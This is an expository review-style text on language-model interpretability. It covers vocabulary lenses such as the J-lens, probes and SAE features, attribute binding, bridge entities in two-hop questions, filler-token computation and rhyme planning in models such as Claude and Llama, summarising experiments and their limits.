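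The appendix adds four more properties: British or American spelling, register, tone, and whether the next clause is singular or plural. The property's name appears at few or no positions when the model only has to continue the text, and at several when it has to name the property. The model continues the text correctly in every case, for example by writing "colour" after a passage with British spelling.

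The question must come before the passage in this experiment. Tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so if the passage came first, the vectors at its tokens would be identical under both questions. But putting the question first means its wording could influence the lens output directly, since the same paper finds that mentioning a concept in a prompt often makes it appear there. "What part of speech" doesn't contain the word "adjective", however, so the model must have derived at least that word from the passage.

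These passages are illustrations, and a label missing from the top ten could still rank eleventh. The correct continuations show that the model uses tense and part of speech in some form without ranking their names highly. They don't show where the model stores these properties, because the experiment changes the question but not the stored property.

### Imagined and real changes

Another experiment in the paper measures the property and its name separately, using 24 texts for each of four properties. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues give the model a text, such as a JavaScript function, and ask it to imagine that the text has a different property, for example that the code is in Python. They compare this with a real Python function. The other three changes are from present to past tense, from noun to verb, and from lowercase to capitals.

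For each property, they build a probe from texts that have it and texts that don't:

$$p = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{property present}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{property absent}].$$

They then remove the probe's J-space component, computed with 25 J-lens vectors, and measure how far an activation lies along the remaining direction. At the same positions, they measure how active the property's name is in the J-lens. They express both measurements in standard deviations from the value without an instruction and average them over the text's tokens and the workspace layers.

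The instruction to imagine a change typically raises the name by several standard deviations but moves the probe by at most about one in any category. A real change moves the probe by three to six standard deviations and only sometimes raises the name. For example, real past-tense sentences move the tense probe by six standard deviations, but "past" remains far down in the lens's ranking.

Some of this difference comes from how the probe works. Real Python contains "def" where JavaScript contains "function", and a word in capitals usually consists of different tokens from the same word in lowercase. A probe built from such texts may partly detect the tokens, which no instruction can change, so the capitalization probe should stay near its baseline when the model is only told to imagine capitals. A word like "walk" would be a harder test because it can be a noun or a verb while its token stays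 the same.

This objection applies less to the past-tense result. Whether the tense probe detects an abstract property or just verb endings, the sentence is in the past tense, and the lens doesn't rank that word highly. So researchers can't use the lens to check whether a model has registered the tense of a text. The appearance of "python" in the lens output also doesn't show that the input contains Python code, since an instruction to imagine Python code has the same effect.

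### Features that no word describes

SAE features allow a broader search than hand-picked properties. Besides the feature for the loop variable of a for-loop that counts down ($\kappa = 0.3$), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues give two other examples with low lens-kurtosis. One responds to the first digit of a page range in an academic citation ($\kappa = 0.5$), and the other to section headers in academic papers written in markdown ($\kappa = 0.3$). The top lens tokens of all three features have no apparent connection to the texts that activate them.

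This is partly because the kurtosis is so close to zero that the scores look much like those of a random direction, and small accidental overlaps can determine which token ranks first.

The way later blocks use a feature can also prevent it from favouring particular tokens. In a citation with the page range "233–241", a model that has detected the page range can predict a dash and then a number larger than 233. In another citation, the second number might have to be larger than 1047. The correct digits depend on the first number, so a feature that marks the first digit of that number can't consistently favour any of them.

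The average Jacobian also dilutes effects that occur only in rare contexts. Suppose a neuron responds to the loop-variable feature only inside a loop that counts down, where one unit of the feature raises the logit of the decrement operator by 2. If one position in a thousand is inside such a loop, the average effect is 0.002. The effect always has the same sign, so it doesn't cancel as in the colour example. The direct path from the feature to $W_U$ is present in every context, so accidental overlaps along that path can easily outweigh the neuron's effect in the list of tokens.

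Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues say that the model needs such features to process text correctly, but that they don't represent a nameable concept that many parts of the model would need. This plausibly explains all three examples. But the texts that activate a feature are only indirect evidence of what it does, so the model may use the "section header" feature for something narrower or broader than its label suggests.

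A single feature may also be too small a unit to study, since a model might have a separate feature for each name a loop variable can take, such as `i`, `j` or `k`. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, look for whole variables instead, using the fact that a variable has only one value at a time. Their method rotates the residual stream and divides it into subspaces, choosing the rotation that brings each activation as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within each subspace. Activations in a subspace that contains one variable cluster around its possible values, so neighbours are close, whereas mixing two variables spreads the activations over all the combinations of their values.

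Huang and Hahn tested the subspaces on parts of GPT-2 Small that earlier research had explained. One variable in these parts is the identity of the previous token, which the model stores at the current position. They replaced the value of one subspace at a time with its value from a text where the variable was different, and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally the effects were distributed over the subspaces. The coefficient is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if one subspace among many has the entire effect. Over five tests, their method averages 0.71, compared with 0.21 for a random rotation and 0.56 for the best of their five baselines. That baseline did better than their method on two of the five tests when they compared the effects without adjusting for the size or variance of the subspaces. The results support the idea that some variables in GPT-2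 have their own subspaces, but the separation is far from perfect.

Every possible value of the variable "previous token" has a name. If the previous token was "Bob", a lens might well list "Bob", but it would not indicate whether "Bob" is the previous token, the current one, or a word the model is about to write.

### Who has which attribute

The same problem arises with any text about several people. Even a perfect list of active words would be the same for "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." and "Alice is cool. Bob is tall." Eight different traits can be assigned to eight people in $8! = 40{,}320$ ways, all of which give the same list. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows that these concepts are present, but not how they relate to one another. Applying the lens at each position separately can recover some of the relations.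 If "tall" appears only at the tokens about Alice, it presumably describes her. This fails when one position contains information about two people.

A model that only added up token vectors would have the same problem, since a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. It needs another variable to bind each attribute to its owner. In *Slot Machines* (2026), Bogdan and Lindsey describe two ways to do this from earlier research. A model can store "tall" at Alice's tokens and look for it there, or it can give "Alice" and "tall" the same tag (a binding ID), such as "first entity", and search for a matching tag. Like the variable in the colour example, a binding ID can affect every answer and still cancel out in the average Jacobian.

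Models use more than order in the text for retrieval. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) studies nine models on ten binding tasks and finds that they combine three mechanisms. A causal model with all three estimates the next-token distributions with 95% agreement.

Models may also store less than we would expect. If a story moves an apple from one box to another several times, a careful reader would note its new location after each move. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* finds that language models retrieve and combine the relevant information at the last token, once the question is known, rather than building up the state step by step. If a lens doesn't show the apple's location in the middle of the story, the model may not have computed it yet.

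Bogdan and Lindsey tested whether a single position can hold information about more than one person. They gave Qwen3-32B 10,000 prompts, each of which describes eight characters in four sentences apiece. Every description implies one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery. They recorded the residual stream at the end of each sentence, at layer 45 of 64, and trained a probe to predict the traits of all the characters so far. The probe consists of four linear classifiers, or slots. For each character $e$, it also learns weights $\alpha_{e,k}$ that depend on the activation and determine how much each slot contributes:

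$$\text{prediction}_e = \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{4} \alpha_{e,k}\, W_k^\top h\Big).$$

On new prompts, the probe predicts the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait well. Accuracy is lower for earlier characters, except the first. The probe uses separate slots for the current and previous characters, and the weights of these slots have a correlation of only 0.11, so "the current character is patient" and "the previous character is patient" are largely separate directions. Because the probe is more flexible than an ordinary linear one, its accuracy may partly reflect its own capacity, but separate probes for each character and position gave a similar pattern of accuracy.

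The researchers then tested whether the model uses the information about the previous character. They gave it lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Carol is funny. David is brave." and asked who came after Alice. They replaced the activations at Bob's and David's tokens with those from a list in which Alice and Carol had traded places. This shifted the answer from Bob towards David. Replacing the attention keys had a larger effect than replacing the values, as we would expect if attention heads look up the character whose predecessor is Alice.

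In another test, they asked the model whether any neighbouring characters had opposite traits. Steering the previous-character direction at the input of the MLP blocks made the model more likely to report a conflict, even though the list contained none.

To answer simpler questions, the model uses the information at Alice's own tokens rather than at Bob's. When the question was whether anyone in the list was tall, changing the activations at Alice's tokens affected the answer, but changing those at Bob's tokens had almost no effect. The result was the same when the model had to name the tall character. A probe can also read Alice's trait at Bob's tokens, where the model uses it to compare neighbours.

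Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, who include Bogdan and Lindsey, see a parallel with their finding that a model can report only information that is in the J-space. The parallel is suggestive, but the probes for the two slots don't use token vectors, so they can't show whether the previous-character slot lies outside the J-space.

Some sentences seem to require two bindings at one token. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", "food" is linked to both people and both verbs. Bogdan and Lindsey followed this with "Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks" and had the models complete statements about who prepares or consumes what. Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance, and larger open models also made frequent mistakes. A model can reach 75% by storing one binding per object and guessing the rest, so a fairly good score doesn't show that it stores both. Most models were almost perfect when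 each fact had its own sentence, and did much better when the object came first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob". Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently on the original sentences. Bogdan and Lindsey had hoped to study how a model stores two bindings at one token, but the open models they could have examined couldn't do the task.

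## Finding the bridge entity in two-hop questions

Unlike syntax and bindings, many of the intermediate answers a model needs have their own tokens. In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the bridge entity is "spider", which is a single token. If the model uses this entity, a vocabulary readout should have a good chance of showing it.

The question has two hops because the answer depends on two facts, that spiders spin webs and that spiders have eight legs. A model could combine them like this. At "webs", attention brings in information from "animal" and "spins", and an MLP block adds a direction for "spider" to the residual stream. A later block combines "spider" with the request for a number of legs and adds a direction for "8". Attention carries this to "is", where the model makes its prediction. The second lookup uses the result of the first, so "spider"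 has to be available before "8".

The model could also reach "8" without using "spider". Texts about webs often mention eight legs, so training may have linked webs to "8" directly.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the J-lens shows "spider" in the intermediate layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers swap the J-lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" at every position, the model's top answer changes from "8" to "6". A direct link from webs to eight legs can't explain this change, because the prompt still mentions webs.

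### Recall of the bridge in Llama 2

Earlier tests gave weaker results. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested each hop separately in three sizes of Llama 2. They used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder.

For the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of the description "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the log probability of the first token of the bridge entity's name. They compared this score with the one from a prompt whose description fits someone else, such as "the singer of 'Thriller'" or "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". If the model didn't identify the singer, the original prompt would score higher about half the time. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it scored higher in up to 71% of cases when the song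 changed and up to 63% when the relation changed. These percentages were higher in the larger models.

The 71% is hard to interpret because it comes from layer 31, the last of the model's 32 layers counting from zero. At that layer, the logit lens gives the model's own output, so the score measures how likely the model is to write "Stevie" next. A text could well continue "the singer of 'Superstition', Stevie Wonder", and a model that predicts this has identified the singer. But nothing computed at the last layer of that position can reach the later tokens where the model gives its answer, since attention in each layer uses only the output of earlier layers. The 63% peak, at layer 20, doesn't have this problem. A control experiment in the paper also supports the score as a rough measure of recall.

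For the second hop, Yang and colleagues changed the activations to raise the recall score, then checked whether the model's output moved closer to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did in about 60% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The first-hop and second-hop tests both succeeded in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. If the two outcomes were independent, we would expect $0.7 \times 0.6 = 42\%$, so the combined figure adds little information beyond the two separate rates.

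The results varied widely between types of question. For up to 23% of the types, the evidence for both hops was strong, with success in more than 80% of cases. The first hop became more reliable as the models grew, but the second did not. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might reflect a limitation of the architecture or of pretraining. They looked for the bridge entity in only one place, and consider their results a possible lower bound.

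If the first hop finishes late, few layers may remain for the second. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran et al., 2024) tested this idea. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), Biran and colleagues located the bridge entity in early layers and the second hop in later ones. They then copied activations from later layers back into earlier ones, giving the model a second pass through the layers in between. This corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers, which suggests that models often have the facts they need but combine them too late to use them.

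### Swapping the bridge

To test the method beyond the spider and the other individual examples in the J-lens paper, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues used 50 two-hop prompts and swapped each bridge for a random entity of the same category. The answer that fits the new bridge became the model's top prediction in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

These results are much stronger than those for Llama 2. Yang and colleagues counted any increase in a score, which happens half the time by chance, whereas a swap to a random entity would rarely produce the one fitting answer by chance. However, the 70% does not estimate how often models answer two-hop questions through a bridge, because the 50 prompts do not represent two-hop questions in general. All the bridges are single tokens, and the researchers describe confirming that a bridge appears in the lens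 before they swap it.

The swap might also change the answer from 8 to 6 without the model looking up how many legs an ant has. Spiders and the number eight often occur together, so the J-lens vector for "spider" may partly point towards "8". Suppose it contains 0.2 units of the vector for "8", and the vector for "ant" contains 0.2 units of the vector for "6". Replacing one unit of "spider" with one unit of "ant" then also replaces 0.2 units of "8" with 0.2 units of "6", which could be enough to change the answer.

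Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tested this by swapping either the bridge ("spider" for "ant") or the answer itself ("8" for "6") at different depths. If the bridge swap worked only because it contained the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the bridge swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent of the model's depth, or about four of the 25 evenly spaced layers the paper reports on.

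Swapping the answers early probably does little because there is not yet much to exchange. If the model has computed "spider" but not the number of legs, the coordinates for "8" and "6" are both small, and a later block still computes "8" from "spider". The timing is therefore evidence that the model uses the bridge entity in a separate step, but only for the prompts on which the swaps worked, because the comparison excludes the failures.

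Those failures could have several causes. The model may have used a shortcut, or it may have used a representation of the bridge that the J-lens vector only partly matches. A swap edits only two directions, so a successful swap doesn't show how much the rest of the bridge's representation contributes.

The bridge entity can be in a different language from the question. For one Chinese prompt about the opposite of "small", the J-lens at intermediate layers shows the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. Swapping the English words for "long" and "longer" changes the output to the Chinese word for "long". Searching the readout only for Chinese words would have missed the tokens that the researchers edited.

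### Three numbers in sequence

Some problems have more than one intermediate answer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it correctly answered with 49. Solving this in steps requires computing $4 + 17 = 21$ and then $21 \times 2 = 42$. Neither 21 nor 42 appears in the prompt or the output.

The J-lens at the final token shows all three numbers. None of them ranks high in the first third of the layers, and then all three climb together. They separate at about 71% of the model's depth, where 21 reaches the top of the list. 42 reaches the top about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. The paper also reports that activation patching identifies the same depths as important for the calculation.

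The peaks come in the order we would expect if the model computes one step after another. The joint climb before them is less informative, because all three numbers have two digits and a prompt that starts with "calc:" presumably makes many such numbers more likely. A researcher who recorded only when each number first entered the top 100 might find no clear order.

In an easier problem, the model had to evaluate $3^2 - 2$ silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. At a token in the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". The model thus did the calculation at a position where the next token had nothing to do with numbers.

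### Models trained to look up one hop at a time

Researchers can't easily check what a commercial model saw in training, so they can't rule out that it memorized an answer. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, avoided this problem by training small GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented facts. The larger of their two datasets has 500 people in five groups of 100, and each person outside the top group has 20 relations, such as "instructor", to people in the next group. The questions chain two, three or four relations, and the test questions use combinations that the model hasn't seen.

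The models learned all three tasks, but they needed about ten times as much training data for each additional hop. About 20,000 questions were enough for two hops, compared with about 200,000 for three and two million for four.

To see how the four-hop model finds its answers, Yao and colleagues trained a linear probe for each person in the chain. Only the last token before the answer consistently encoded all four people, including the answer itself. They then patched this token's residual stream with the one from a question whose chain differed by one person. Changing the first person had the strongest effect in the first layer and little effect in higher layers. Changing the second mattered mainly in layers two and three, and changing the third and fourth mattered in successively later layers.

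Two-hop questions are the clearest case of a model working through a chain of steps in successive layers. The probes and patches don't depend on $W_U$, so the order of the steps isn't an artefact of when each name becomes readable in a lens.

Yao and colleagues also prove a bound on the number of layers $L$ that a model needs for $k$ hops. With $p$ bits of precision, width $d$ and $H$ attention heads per layer, and with attention patterns that don't depend on the person in the question, there are relations for which

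$$L \ge \frac{k}{8\,p\,d\,H}.$$

For a fixed model size, the bound grows in proportion to $k$, as the layer-by-layer lookup does. But it is far too loose to explain the lookup in the paper's own model. The smallest GPT-2 has a width of 768 and 12 heads, so at 16 bits of precision the denominator is about 1.2 million. The bound would then require a second layer only for chains of more than a million hops, so the experiments are much better evidence for the lookup than the theorem is.

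Ordinary training text does not include millions of four-hop questions about one set of facts, so training on it may never push a model to learn such an orderly procedure.

### A bridge that the model computes but cannot use

A readout can also show the right bridge entity when the model goes on to give the wrong answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer model on symbolic facts of the form $(e_1, r, e_2)$, where relation $r$ leads from entity $e_1$ to entity $e_2$. They divided the facts into two sets. The model learned every fact individually, but its two-hop training questions used facts from only one set.

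After long training, the model answered new two-hop questions perfectly when both facts came from the set used in two-hop training. Accuracy also improved when only the first fact came from outside that set. It stayed near chance when the second fact came from outside the set, even though the model had learned both facts.

A two-hop question has the form $e_1, r_1, r_2$, so the model can identify the bridge $e_2$ once it reaches $r_1$. The logit lens at that position gives the bridge a high probability by layer 5. After that layer, the probability of the final answer rises at $r_2$. To test whether the vector at $r_1$ represents the bridge, Zhang and colleagues replaced it with the vector from a different fact that leads to the same entity. Late in training, the model still gave the right answer, so the vector had become largely independent of the fact that produced it. When they added noise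 to the vector instead, performance dropped.

The problem seems to lie in the upper layers. When the model recalls a single fact, the lower layers have retrieved the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only have to convert it into an output. A linear map from layer 5 to the last layer reproduces this conversion almost perfectly. The linear map fits much less well on two-hop questions, because the upper layers have to combine the bridge with the second relation. They were trained to do this only on facts that appeared as the second hop.

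A further experiment supports this explanation. Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers on the missing facts, supplying each entity and relation as a hidden vector instead of a token. This training included no two-hop questions, but it substantially improved the model's answers to the ones it had been getting wrong. Using the same weights for the lower and upper halves of the model also worked, because a fact learned in one half is then available in the other.

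In a readout alone, the questions the model answers correctly and those it gets wrong could look much the same at layer 5. Seeing the bridge entity there is evidence that the model has completed the first hop, but not that it will complete the second.

### Answers that appear before their bridges

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same layer-by-layer order in two pretrained models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3-8B. They used questions of up to four hops about real facts, and kept only those where the model correctly answered the whole question and every single-hop part.

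Patchscopes reads a vector by having the model describe it. The researcher takes a vector from the model's run on the original question and inserts it into a second prompt, in place of a placeholder. The second prompt is a list of names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East". If the model then writes about Canada, the vector presumably encoded Canada. The method works for names of any length and, unlike the logit lens, doesn't assume that an early layer uses the same coordinates as the last layer.

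Liu and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which each entity appeared in such a description. They looked at the last token of the subject, which is the entity named in the question, and at the last token of the whole question. In a step-by-step computation, the first bridge should appear at the subject before the answer appears at the end. These are the average layers without any filtering of the descriptions:

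| Model | Hops | First bridge, at the subject | Answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J-6B | 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J-6B | 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3-8B | 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3-8B | 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3-8B | 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

For two-hop questions, the entities appear in the expected order in both models. For four-hop questions in Llama 3, the answer appears first, by more than a layer, which Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion. If the averages reflect when the model computes each entity, the last token can't have used the first bridge to find the answer, because in layer 4 it can only read what the subject's vector contains by that layer.

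The averages in the table don't show an inversion in GPT-J. The evidence for one in this model comes mostly from comparing entities with later bridges, or from within the last token, where the answer to a four-hop question appears at layer 9.47 and the three bridges appear between layers 10 and 13. There were only 42 four-hop questions for GPT-J, compared with 275 for Llama 3.

The earliest layer is also a fragile measure, because a single chance match in a shallow layer can lower it. For example, if a question asks for an official language, "English" is a good guess even before the model has identified the country. Liu and colleagues filtered out descriptions that seemed too generic, and the inversion in Llama 3's four-hop questions remained. The filtering makes chance matches a less likely explanation, but the model could still be guessing early from the type of question.

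This guess is close to their own explanation. They propose that the early layers recall many facts that might be relevant, at the subject and at later tokens, and that attention in deeper layers selects the one that answers the question. The orderly sequence in two-hop questions would then be the most common pattern of recall rather than a fixed procedure.

To see whether the early answer matters, they ran each question with noise added to the subject's embedding. They then copied single activations from this corrupted run into a normal one and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, corrupting early activations at the last tokens had a larger effect than corrupting those at the subject, and the difference grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, the last tokens mattered much less than the subject.

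So in Llama 3, the model with the clearest inversion, the early answer seems to have the smaller influence on the output. The model may barely use this early answer and instead find the answer again through the bridges. The results cast doubt on the idea that models use entities in the order they become readable. They are weaker evidence that models skip the bridges.

### Telling a shortcut from a hidden bridge

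If a readout doesn't list the bridge entity, the model may have used a shortcut. Or it may have encoded the bridge in a format the readout doesn't translate, or at a position or layer the researcher didn't examine.

Liu and colleagues count it as a shortcut when a model answers the two-hop question correctly but gets one of its parts wrong. A model that doesn't know who sang "Superstition" but can name the singer's mother has probably reached the answer without first identifying Stevie Wonder. Checking the parts catches some shortcuts but not all, since a model can know both facts and still skip that step.

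A better test is to move the supposed bridge into a different question. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) does this with Gemma-2-27B. The prompts are lists of examples such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," where the model should answer "Ottawa". Each pair links a city to its country's capital, but the country, which is the bridge, never appears. Other prompts replace the cities with universities or landmarks, or the capitals with the countries' telephone codes.

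The researchers took activations from a prompt that links universities to telephone codes and patched them into one that links cities to capitals. Suppose the first prompt ends with EPFL, a Swiss university, and the second with Birmingham. If the model goes straight from EPFL to the code 41, the patch would carry over "41" or nothing useful. If the model represents Switzerland along the way, the patch should make it answer "Bern", which is not the original answer to either prompt.

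Patching a single pair of attention heads in layer 24, at the last token, made the capital of the patched-in country the model's top answer more than 40% of the time and put it in the top ten at least 73% of the time. Without the patch, that capital typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. These heads also produced similar outputs for prompts about the same country, whatever the prompts started from or asked for.

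This experiment doesn't require a vocabulary readout, so it would work even if the country had no token or the heads used a format that no lens could decode. A positive result is good evidence against a shortcut, but a negative result for one component would be only weak evidence for one, since the bridge could be elsewhere in the model. The same mechanism was weaker and noisier in the smaller Gemma-2-2B, which is much less accurate on this task.

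Another way to rule out memorized answers is to make up the problem. Brauer and colleagues used systems of equations with random numbers and meaningless variable names, such as "If ab=51; da=2ab-21; ... what is 3da-79?". The model can't have learned a direct link between the question and the answer, so it has to compute at least some of the steps, although it could still combine several into one.

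### Bridges at other positions

Brauer and colleagues mainly studied where intermediate results go when a model has extra positions. They placed meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer, which gave the model more residual-stream vectors. On the equations, this raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, from 31% to 61%, and that of Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, from 18% to 36%. Filler placed before the question didn't help.

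In another task, the model must add two recalled numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Without filler, the logit lens on DeepSeek V3 shows the two numbers only weakly at the answer position, but it clearly shows their sum when the answer is correct. With ten dots as filler, the first number is most visible at the first few dots and the second at later ones. The sum appears in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answers incorrectly, both numbers are still visible but the sum is not, so the model has retrieved the facts without adding them.

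The filler holds copies of the two numbers, which a researcher who read only the answer position could easily miss. To test whether the model uses these copies, Brauer and colleagues transplanted the stored attention keys and values at the filler positions between questions that shared one fact and differed in the other. With 50 dots, transplanting the whole filler region moved the source question's answer up from rank 88 to rank 18. Transplanting only the 12 positions where the first number was often readable produced 93% of this improvement, while transplanting the remaining 41 moved the answer by only 12 ranks.

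In this case, the lens found the positions that mattered. But the transplant replaced everything stored at those positions, so it doesn't show that the model uses the same directions as the lens. The transplant also rarely made the model give the other question's answer. In a simpler task with one fact and 100 dots, this happened 13% of the time.

In one of Brauer and colleagues' tasks, which closely resembles the spider question, the model must give the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. The bridge is the city's name, Chandigarh. They combined the logit-lens readouts from all filler positions and the second half of the layers, then subtracted the average over other questions to remove tokens that always rank high. On questions of this kind, the bridge was among the top two words for 67% of the questions DeepSeek V3 answered correctly and 62% of those Kimi K2 answered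 correctly. They accepted Chinese words as well as English ones, since both models often use Chinese internally.

A language model that interpreted the top 50 tokens named the bridge in over 90% of cases. That figure partly measures how well an interpreter can infer the bridge from related words. On the two-fact sums, keeping only the numbers in DeepSeek V3's lists reduced the interpreter's success from 82% to 36%.

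Zhang and colleagues found the bridge at the first relation, Yao and colleagues at the last token before the answer, and Brauer and colleagues across the filler. Because the position varies, searching every position and layer can reduce the risk of missing the bridge. But checking more places also makes the right word more likely to appear somewhere by chance, so such a search needs a control like the subtracted average.

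### Number words and the format of a bridge

Results are hardest to interpret when a readout covers the right place but the model represents the bridge entity in a format the readout isn't designed for. Sometimes the tokenizer splits the entity's name into several tokens. In other cases, the name is a single token, but the model's representation of the entity may not match that token's vector.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues came across a possible example when they tested whether one J-lens vector can serve many purposes. They wrote prompts about different attributes of the same thing, such as the capital, main language and continent of France. They then applied the same vector swap to every prompt, for example from "France" to "China". If different parts of the model use the same vector, each answer should change to the one for China.

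The full test covers countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each and 12 swaps for each kind, for 192 swaps in total. The answer that fit the swap ranked first in 76 of them (40%). Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 (53%). Swaps worked best for countries and mostly failed for number words.

The swaps failed mostly on words that were weakly present beforehand, as measured by the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the word's J-lens vector. Number words had the lowest similarity of the four categories. A swap does little if the component to remove is small, as with the character counts during line wrapping.

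The paper offers two explanations. The model may compute with small integers outside the J-space, through circuits that don't use the shared format. Or it may use a shared representation of small integers that doesn't line up with the J-lens vectors for the number words, in which case the lens would be using the wrong directions for those integers.

The difficulty doesn't extend to all numbers. The lens shows 21 and 42 in the arithmetic problem, and swapping numerals changes the line length that the model outputs. But the model calculated those two-digit numbers, while the number words in the failed swaps were already in the prompt. The model may use "three" without first converting it into another form.

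The published swaps use only the J-lens vectors for these number words, so they leave both explanations open. To tell them apart, a researcher could build a direction for each number word without the lens, for example from the average activations on prompts that contain it. If swapping these directions changed the answers to all four kinds of question, the model would have a shared representation of the number that the J-lens vectors fail to match. If each kind of question needed its own direction, separate circuits would be more likely.

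## Finding plans for later words

A bridge entity helps a model choose its next token. When a model writes a poem or a program, it may also need to prepare for a word several tokens away. For example, in the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the model has to write "a" or "an" before it writes the profession, and "an" is right only if the profession starts with a vowel sound.

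Here, a plan is a representation that concerns later content, exists before the model has to write it, and changes what the model writes in the meantime. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, state this as two conditions. In forward planning, the representation causes the model to write a particular word or concept later. In backward planning, it also causes the model to write a context in which that word fits, such as "an" before "accountant". In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" at "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would have written "is" before the name of any city, so this is not backward planning.

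A probe's ability to predict later words also isn't enough to show that the model planned them. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe on its early activations could probably predict the tenth number, although the model only has to add two each time.

### Preparation that isn't a plan

Work at one position can help later positions without any plan. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) compares two ways this help can arise. In pre-caching, the model does work at the current position that only later positions need. In breadcrumbs, the features most useful for the next token happen to be useful later too. Ordinary training can produce either. "Myopic" training removes the incentive to pre-cache by leaving errors at later positions out of the gradient. If a model trained this way performs almost as well as an ordinary one, the ordinary model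 did little pre-caching. That was the case for GPT-2, but pre-caching became more important in larger models.

Even pre-caching isn't necessarily planning. When Claude 3.5 Haiku stores the line width at a line break, it prepares for a decision many tokens later, but the width doesn't specify any word on the next line.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) tests which features make later tokens predictable in Gemma 2. It fits linear maps from the residual stream to tokens up to five positions further ahead, then compares how much each map relies on a feature with a score for how strongly that feature is pre-cached. The correlation is negative at every distance, which the paper takes as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. But this test covers only preparation that helps to predict particular tokens. A stored line width is very little help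 in predicting which word comes three tokens later, so a linear map would barely use it even if the model depended on it.

### How much one vector reveals about later tokens

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) provided an early measurement of look-ahead. It used a single residual-stream vector in GPT-J-6B to predict the tokens the model would produce after the next one, with more than 48% accuracy at some layers. Some of these tokens are presumably easy to predict. For example, "City" is a good guess once a model is about to write "New York".

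The signal fades quickly in ordinary text. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained linear probes on texts that Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models had continued. When predicting eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than a baseline based only on token frequency. They learned from only 1,000 texts, so they may have missed weaker signals. But similar probes trained on the same number of rhyming couplets did much better. They could often predict the rhyme at the end of the second line from the vector at the line break, which comes on average eight tokens earlier.

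How far ahead a model's activations carry information about later tokens therefore depends on the text. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports the same for models trained on artificial tasks. When the text is generated by a formal grammar, the computation before the next token is informative mainly about the next few tokens. When the task is path-finding, it stays comparatively informative about tokens further along. This makes sense, since it is hard to choose the first step of a path without some idea of the rest.

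### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

Couplets are a convenient test of planning because the first line determines the sound of the second line's last word. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To find out when it settled on "rabbit", they used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce the outputs of the MLP blocks. As Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) recount in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break.

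Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the line to "His hunger was a powerful habit". The comparison with "like" disappeared too, so the edit affected the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. When Lindsey and colleagues injected a direction for "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it", the model wrote "green" instead of a rhyme. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes this evidence as a small number of persuasive examples from one closed model.

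*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* repeats the idea with the J-lens, which needs no transcoder. Given the first line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens already shows "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers swap "fight" for "light", the model ends the line with "morning light" instead of "coming fight".

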